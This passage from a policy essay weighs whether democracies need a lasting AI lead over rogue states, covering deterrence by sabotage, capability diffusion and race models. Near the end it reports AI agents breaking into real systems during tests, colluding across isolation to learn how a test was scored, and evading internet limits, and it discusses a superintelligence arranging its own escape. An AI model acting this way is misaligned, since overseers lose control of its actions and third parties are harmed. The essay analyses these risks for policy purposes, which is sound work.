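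Dodge and Hochberg's objection is strong against rules about how states use AI, but much weaker against tracking chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. They also want strict controls on chips for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which Washington would impose without those countries' cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja's essay, written ten months earlier, offers an answer to the problem of cheating, which is that a state that broke an agreement would risk losing its AI project to sabotage. This works only if other states can detect the cheating.

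### Whether anyone could see the line being crossed

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier AI development, tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence. For example, a state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and other states must be able to see it cross. The essay finds MAIM weakest here. Companies automate their research gradually, so there may be no clear start to a recursion, and training a model for ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research. In September 2026, Amodei described this kind of gradual change when he said that AI had begun helping to build its own successors.

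Inspections would help, but the essay argues that the case for them is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, yet a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, also argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than he and his colleagues admit.

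Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human help would be a clear enough line. They write that in most projections this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American grid.

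The power grid example helps Hendrycks and Khoja's case because everyone would notice a blackout. A vague threshold can deter if violations are obvious, but a recursion inside a data centre might be hard to define and hard to see. MIRI would therefore draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor these much more easily, though the world would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines if waiting for a recursion proved too late.

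### Whether sabotage would stop a project or start a war

Sabotage may also do too little damage. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm built to damage Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected, according to MIRI. In the war games that the essay describes, American and Chinese players often slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them. To deter a government that expects to win world dominance, a rival might have to threaten its power grid or its cities as well, at a much greater risk of war.

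In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to stop its AI programme voluntarily, because it loses the programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage. The researchers also fear that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early, and they call the threat "unilateral and coercive".

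Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. They argue that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. An agreed escalation ladder would at least make each side's actions easier to interpret. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't end a project, because the targeted state would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer research methods. If that state refused every inspection and fortified its data centres, it would reveal its intentions.

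Their reply is persuasive if great powers would sabotage each other's projects anyway, but if they would not, publishing a ladder of escalating attacks could make a war more likely. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from December 2025, Delaney puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 per cent. If it did, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These numbers are one analyst's judgement, but they make MAIM less likely than not, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as the default.

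Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. MAIM needs American data centres to remain vulnerable, so the United States could not fully follow both MAIM and the rideout strategy.

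### Could a rogue state be the saboteur?

North Korea has no frontier project for the United States to sabotage, so a threat of mutual sabotage would not deter it. It may also have a stronger motive than China to attack. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot compete in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models. The same reasoning applies to North Korea, though a government that hopes to steal a model has reason to let someone finish building it.

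North Korea could probably carry out the lower steps of the ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, is enough to spy on most AI companies. The disguised IT workers North Korea places abroad might also get inside a company. But a missile attack on an American data centre would invite retaliation that the regime might not survive.

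Covert sabotage is harder to deter. The United States might not know who did it, and North Korea is already under such heavy sanctions that few penalties short of force remain. American companies would have to rely mainly on keeping intruders out, but a deal with China to leave data centres open to sabotage could also expose them to North Korea. The United States might also blame China for damage done by North Korea. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not need attribution, because a developer will fear sabotage no matter who might carry it out, but a government that has been attacked still has to decide whom to punish.

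### Nonproliferation without the rivals

Amodei would build his system of controls around a coalition of democracies and admit others later. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) objects that such a coalition could not inspect the places where many of the risks lie, and that countries that had no part in writing its rules would have little reason to obey them. He notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends. He wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification, and a body with broader membership than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems. He admits that verification is difficult, and in 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of talks on inspections for biological weapons, but he sees the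 difficulty as a reason to start early.

As long as the United States and its allies make the best chips, they can keep most of them from North Korea without China's consent. They cannot do the same with model weights, because Chinese developers often publish theirs. They therefore need China's help to keep dangerous models out of circulation, and they would be asking for it while using export controls to hold back China's own AI.

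## The case that a lead only buys time to prepare

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors indefinitely. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, shares their fear of engineered diseases and AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, but she expects any attempt to withhold the technology to fail. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she proposes that governments plan for that failure. They can prepare during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide spread, because they already know what attackers will soon be able to do.

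Toner modifies the comparison with uranium by imagining that a bomb needs less uranium every year, and that the uranium needs less enrichment. Inspectors could start by watching a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. She argues that AI follows this pattern because a task that takes a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

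She therefore separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Export controls on chips can limit the number of developers able to train the largest models, but they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, which may be enough for a model that was at the frontier two years earlier.

### How capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

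*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why leaders can stay ahead even as capabilities spread. In the paper's model, a developer's performance depends on how much it spends on training compute and how much performance each dollar buys. The formula is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

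Training a program to label a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over roughly that period, the computing power a dollar could buy for AI doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed to train such a program every nine months. Together, those two rates would halve the cost about every six and a half months, which is close to the actual rate.

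Falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach levels nobody has reached before. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with a dangerous "Capability X". A large developer reaches it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By then, the large developer has moved far beyond it.

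The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new techniques, and that nobody can use an AI model they did not train. The paper then relaxes each assumption. Leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and now keep their best algorithms secret, which widens the gap. Theft, paid access and published weights narrow it, and these are North Korea's only realistic routes to advanced AI.

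A lead can also disappear because the leader has no useful improvements left to make. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer gives a useful advantage. Some dangerous tools may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of the same period. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

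### What a 12-month lead is worth

A state can have a large lead in AI and still be safe for only a short time. Suppose researchers measure an AI system by the longest task it can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose also that this length doubles every four months and that a follower is 12 months behind the leader. The leader is then three doublings ahead, so its system can handle tasks eight times as long (2³). But if a system becomes dangerous once it can complete a 40-hour task, the follower's system will become dangerous only 12 months after the leader's.

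| Month | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| 12 | 320 hours | 40 hours |
| 24 | 2,560 hours | 320 hours |

The follower crosses the danger level in month 12. It then has the dangerous capability, even though the leader is still eight times ahead.

The capability gap created by a 12-month lead depends on the pace of progress. If the length of task AI can complete doubled every two months, the gap would be 64-fold, and if it doubled once a year, the gap would be twofold. Whatever the pace, the follower would reach the danger level 12 months after the leader. Faster progress widens the gap, as advocates of a wide lead say, but it gives defenders no extra time. It makes their job harder, because more new dangers may appear in each 12-month period.

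The relative lead matters most in contests of skill, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading and lawsuits, in which a slightly better model can win most of the reward. Pruet and colleagues describe a military version, in which some plans look attractive for the first several moves and turn out badly only later. If only one side's AI can predict that far ahead, that side can use such plans to trap its opponent. A modest difference in foresight could then have a large effect on the outcome.

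For weapons that cause mass casualties, whether a rogue state's AI reaches a certain level of capability matters more than how far it trails the leader's. A virus designed with last year's model is just as infectious after a better model comes out. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

Cyberattacks can fall into either category, depending on what the defender has done. Toner treats hacking the power grid as a fixed-capability danger, whereas Pilz and colleagues use cybersecurity as their main example of a field where a better model can protect against a worse one. If a utility keeps using the best available model to find and repair flaws, the attacker has to compete with that model. If the utility has not updated its software for ten years, the attacker needs only enough skill to break into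 ten-year-old software. The value of the lead therefore depends on how fast defenders patch their systems.

### Using the time

Most plans for controlling AI try to influence which systems developers build and who can use them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, ask what a society can do once a dangerous capability has spread. They compare this to adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions. Their framework gives a type of intervention for each step from an attacker's use of AI to the first harm and then to the wider damage.

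- Avoidance makes an attack harder to attempt, or makes the attacker expect to pay for it.
- Defence reduces the chance that an attempted attack succeeds.
- Remedy limits the damage from an attack that has succeeded.

The paper applies the framework to a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Governments could avoid some attacks by cooperating to prosecute attackers and by detecting intruders in important networks before they do damage. Operators could defend themselves by using AI to find and fix flaws and by sharing warnings with one another. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

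The mix should be different for a rogue state, because threats of punishment are more likely to deter a government than a terrorist group. Remedies have the advantage that they don't depend on who the attacker is or how good its model was. A hospital with working generators can keep running through a blackout whether the cause was a frontier model, an old open-weight model or a storm.

Toner lists similar measures against biological attacks. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers, and governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and pay for vaccines that work against many related viruses. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not a biosecurity expert. Most of these measures don't require a country to have the best AI.

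She also suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, for example by keeping new frontier models private for a time, or by recognising the danger earlier. Some AI companies already run trials that measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun, and that governments should start work without waiting for a model that could clearly provide such help.

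Institutions may still adapt too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out, and checking whether it worked. They call a society's capacity to keep doing this "resilience." In their example of smoking, governments took decades to act after the dangers were widely understood. A buffer of a year or two would be far too short at that speed.

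Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", give a more encouraging precedent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download the tools, but they helped defenders more, because defenders had deeper access to their own systems and paid for much of the work. They acknowledge that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping websites offline.

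Governments neglect this kind of preparation because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas an order to a few AI companies is quick and puts the burden on the firms that created the risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that relying on such orders is fragile, since one discovery that made training much cheaper could make them ineffective. That is a good reason to prepare, but governments may not do it well, because adaptation depends on ordinary administration, which the essay itself says the US federal government does poorly.

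### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the spread of a technology can also be a source of national power. According to the summary in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), Ding holds that countries rise when they adopt a general-purpose technology across many parts of their economy. He rejects the older theory that they rise by dominating a few leading industries, where the first country to innovate captures most of the profit.

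Ding's standard example is electricity. A factory gained little by replacing its steam engine with one large electric motor, because belts and shafts still carried the power to every machine. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory accordingly. Schneider and Mittelsteadt, in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, quote Ding as saying that it took more than five decades after the key inventions for this to happen. They also describe how the United States overcame Germany's lead in chemical invention in the late nineteenth century by training more chemical engineers to apply European discoveries.

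In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding argued that China looks much less like a scientific superpower when measured by its ability to spread technology rather than invent it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) sets out his view that the United States is preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence when it should be preparing for a "diffusion marathon".

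In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) extend the theory to armed forces. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes military power slowly, through many applications and through higher industrial output. Armed forces also need a civilian economy that can supply the skills, equipment and infrastructure. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak. Russian electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and Russia's forces could not exploit electricity as fully as Britain's did.

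An article in The Cipher Brief argued in 2026 that a lead of a few months means almost nothing on the battlefield, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Its example was models that soldiers can reach only through the cloud, which an enemy could cut off in a war. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count innovation as only one of at least five AI races with China. Two of the others are to integrate AI into national security organisations and into the economy.

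If Aschenbrenner's forecast comes true, the five decades that electricity took may be a poor guide to AI. An AI system that can do engineering work might help an army or a company reorganise, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. But people would still have to approve the changes, buy the equipment and trust the results.

Ding's theory is a better guide to whether North Korea could win a long war than to whether it could carry out one devastating attack. Ding and Dafoe reject the idea that general-purpose technologies automatically close the gap between leaders and laggards. A poor, isolated country should find it very hard to spread AI through its industry and armed forces, even if it can download excellent models. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. A small team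 with a good model could rob a bank or damage a power grid while the rest of the country hardly used AI.

Ding's history also gives a reason to doubt that denial will last. Masoud (2026) draws on it in *Diffuse and Democratize* to argue that no great power has ever monopolised a general-purpose technology. Britain tried to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating during the Industrial Revolution, but they left anyway and industry spread.

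### The reply from those who want a lasting lead

Supporters of a lasting lead can accept that capabilities spread and still want them to spread later. If it takes 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment in a power grid, a six-month delay will leave most of the work unfinished. Amodei similarly described a lead as a buffer that democracies could use to build AI more carefully. Toner herself favours limited efforts to slow the spread of dangerous models. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation would be satisfied with a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that delay can help defenders, but they think it will last a few months at most. This part of the dispute depends on how long the lead is and how much freedom and commercial benefit a country would give up to extend it.

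The second part of the reply is that a stronger model may produce defences that no amount of ordinary preparation could. Toner has heard people argue that the next generation of AI could stop cyberattacks by the current one, or develop vaccines against viruses that the current one helped design. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and contain threats before people notice them. Pilz and colleagues add that a country with more chips could run more copies of its defensive models, which would be an advantage even if the attacker's model was equally good.

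Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases, and she would count it as one use of the buffer. Pilz and colleagues explain what could prevent it. A defensive system might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which would create new risks. Protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might require monitoring their private messages. A new vaccine would still have to be tested, manufactured and distributed, and a better model might speed up those steps but not eliminate them.

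Even so, preparation has limits. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine made specifically for a virus that does not exist yet, so after an attack a country might depend on having better AI than the attacker. To keep that advantage, it would need to stay ahead. A general pause in AI development would not preserve its lead, because smaller developers would keep getting more from their existing budgets. Pilz and colleagues conclude that neither preparation nor better AI may be enough against capabilities that overwhelmingly favour the attacker. They think governments might then have to restrict the research itself.

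## The case that racing does more harm than the lead does good

Pilz and colleagues would restrict AI research as a last resort, if defence could not keep up. Opponents of racing want to hold back the most powerful systems before anyone builds them. Most of them accept that a lead over hostile states is worth having, but they object to getting it by racing China to build ever more capable systems.

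Critics of racing reject different premises of the case for it. Max Tegmark denies that the winner would control what it had built. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if superintelligence would decide wars, racing to build it would endanger the state that raced. Nathan Robinson, writing in the magazine Current Affairs, denies that the United States is the responsible side in the race.

### A race to something nobody can control

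Tegmark's essay *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* calls the AI contest between the United States and China a "suicide race" because both sides would lose heavily if either built AGI. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark expects that if the United States races, China will too, and that both will cut corners on safety.

His main premise is that companies will learn to build artificial general intelligence before anyone learns to control it. He argues that developers mostly train models not to say harmful things, which reveals little about the models' goals. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to express his views. He also expected the first such system to combine a language model with memory, databases and the ability to run code, and thought research on controlling these combinations had barely begun.

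Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that people could lose control of AI, and disagree with Tegmark mainly about how likely that is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review whose author found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems posed a large threat to human survival or that they posed none. Tegmark is more certain than this evidence justifies. But his argument doesn't need certainty, because even a modest chance of losing control would be a large risk to take for a lead over countries that cannot build such systems anyway.

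An escaped AI system could also destroy the lead. Rendall and colleagues quote researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence might send its code, with engineering instructions, to governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. North Korea's government has less to lose than most. The idea is speculative, but the security that companies design to stop thieves might not stop a model that arranged its own escape.

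Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems built for specific purposes. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards, but they could not build general intelligence until they had shown, with numbers, that it was safe enough, as jet engine makers must show that failures are extremely rare. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

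Much of what leading states want to use against rogue states would count as tool AI, including better missile interceptors and programs that find flaws in a power grid's software. But it is hard to decide which systems are only tools. A system built to find software flaws might also break into a network nobody told it to enter, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) work out what follows from two assumptions made by advocates of racing, without taking a position on how likely people are to lose control of AI. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a military advantage large enough to defeat even a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both hold, a state that raced would have to get past three dangers.

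The first danger is war, because China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or a limited strike on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue much the same in their case for deterrence. Security good enough to keep out Chinese spies would give China more reason to attack, while weaker security could let it copy the work and keep pace. China might hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

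Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, are less sure there would be an attack. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States fighting a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless, though a visible intelligence explosion might change that. They also worry that a race would leave commanders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent, and a state like North Korea might be tempted.

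Even if the United States avoided war, it would still have to control its AI system. A system that could defeat any rival's armed forces could also defeat America's. For one state to gain so much before others caught up, progress would have to be extremely fast, and engineers would then have little time to develop new methods of control.

The last danger is that the few officials or executives in charge of a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much more likely to succeed and that a hurried, secret project would escape the oversight needed to prevent one.

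Advocates of racing can make the more modest claim that AI gives its owner a steady advantage rather than a decisive one, which would leave China little reason to start a war over it. But coming second would then be survivable, so states would have less reason to take risks to come first. Anthropic's picture of a continuing contest with no finish line is closer to this claim than to Aschenbrenner's.

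Katzke and Futerman think the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. Many people think a race is unavoidable because they see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative figures, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

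Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. With payoffs like these, inspectors would need to provide only modest reassurance.

The answer changes if a government expects to gain more by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would also hold back. If it were worth more than 10, holding back would never be the better choice. Governments that trust their own engineers will put a high value on racing alone. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe such a case, in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if the United States did not. A US government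 concerned only with its own survival would then build the system.

They also think an agreement would be easier to verify than most arms control. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and a country could keep those centres separate from the computers its army and economy relied on. MIRI's objection to MAIM applies here too, since a forbidden project might be hard to distinguish from ordinary AI development.

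### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why a developer might skimp on safety and how a lead could help. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

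Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

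s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so in Armstrong and colleagues' formula it chooses a safety level of s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the second team could overtake it by choosing one just under 0.4. The second team's expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

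| Lead (D) | Disaster at enmity 0.25 | Disaster at enmity 0.5 | Disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Both sides can use these results. Advocates of a wide lead can point out that it lets the leader take precautions without losing, which is the buffer Amodei wants democracies to have. Opponents of racing can cite the extreme danger of a close race and the finding that halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead.

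More competitors also make a disaster more likely when capabilities are public, because the best two teams tend to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. If two teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, the chance is 50 per cent. This weakens the hope that openness will calm the race, although inspectors could confirm that a country had no superintelligence project without revealing how good its engineers were.

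The lead in the formula is over the second-ranked team. If the teams are companies and the best two are both American, neither can rely on a lead of several months over China to slow down. In his September plan, Amodei addresses this by asking companies in democracies to agree on limits before their governments approach authoritarian governments.

Armstrong and colleagues left out many complications. They mention that, unlike in their model, real teams may be unsure how capable their rivals are, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their precautions over time. The model also omits theft, which would let the second team catch up without taking risks, and safety research that teams could share. Nobody knows how many months of real lead correspond to a D of 0.2, so the percentages are not forecasts.

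The model also assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or to race and accept a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they are nearly level and fear defeat more, both race. In some cases, they would pause only if they trusted each other.

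Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Anyone who wants the United States to use its lead to work on safety has to consider this possibility. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

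### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The race model predicts this behaviour, because it assumes that a developer can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

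The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

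Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and the Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around limits on its internet access. Later that month Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

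These pauses are evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. No treaty required them, and neither company waited for China to stop. But they were short, and they came only after agents had exceeded their limits. A company can pause for a few weeks without losing its position, whereas solving the problem of control might take years.

In September, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a wider slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had written in August that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and unenforceable. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

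### Whether the leading state is the responsible one

Even if companies could control their systems, the case for a lead assumes that the leading countries would use it well. Robinson disputes this in Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*. He argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether it attacks them. By that test, he considers the United States more dangerous than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars that followed the September 11 attacks, and the seizure of Venezuela's president.

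Robinson also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which arms itself in response. The word "entente" reminds him of the alliances before the First World War, which drew their members into a general war after a local crisis.

His question is the right one to ask about a foreign threat, but he applies it unevenly. He calls the China threat "baseless" and does not mention Taiwan. North Korea and Iran would also do badly on his test, since North Korea robs foreign businesses online and Iran arms militias in other countries. His argument is therefore stronger against trying to dominate China than against defending a country from rogue states.

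A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested whether the leading state would accept limits on its own use of AI. Anthropic had signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

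In February 2026, Anthropic refused to remove its limits. On 3 March, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, barred its products from military contracts as a supply chain risk. He relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed about them. In August, a federal court in California struck down the ban under one of the laws, finding that it was an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

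On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm, and that Anthropic was banned for refusing a contract term, not for its public statements. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

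Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

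The Pentagon can reasonably argue that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Its refusal to accept the limits does not prove that it planned to spy on Americans. But Amodei asks only one restraint of democracies, that they not turn AI against their own people, and the leading democracy barred a company that tried to write part of that restraint into a contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same law against other American suppliers whose limits conflict with its wishes.

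The case also shows a difference between the United States and its autocratic rivals, since Anthropic could sue the military and win one of its two lawsuits. A Chinese company probably could not do the same. Katzke and Futerman, writing about power at home, ask whether such checks would survive a race for superintelligence.

The ban also took away part of the military's technological advantage. Claude was already in use in classified systems, but the Pentagon had set a deadline of 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If that report is right,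 the leading state used its AI in one of the operations Robinson cites as aggression.

### Whether a lead over rogue states needs a race

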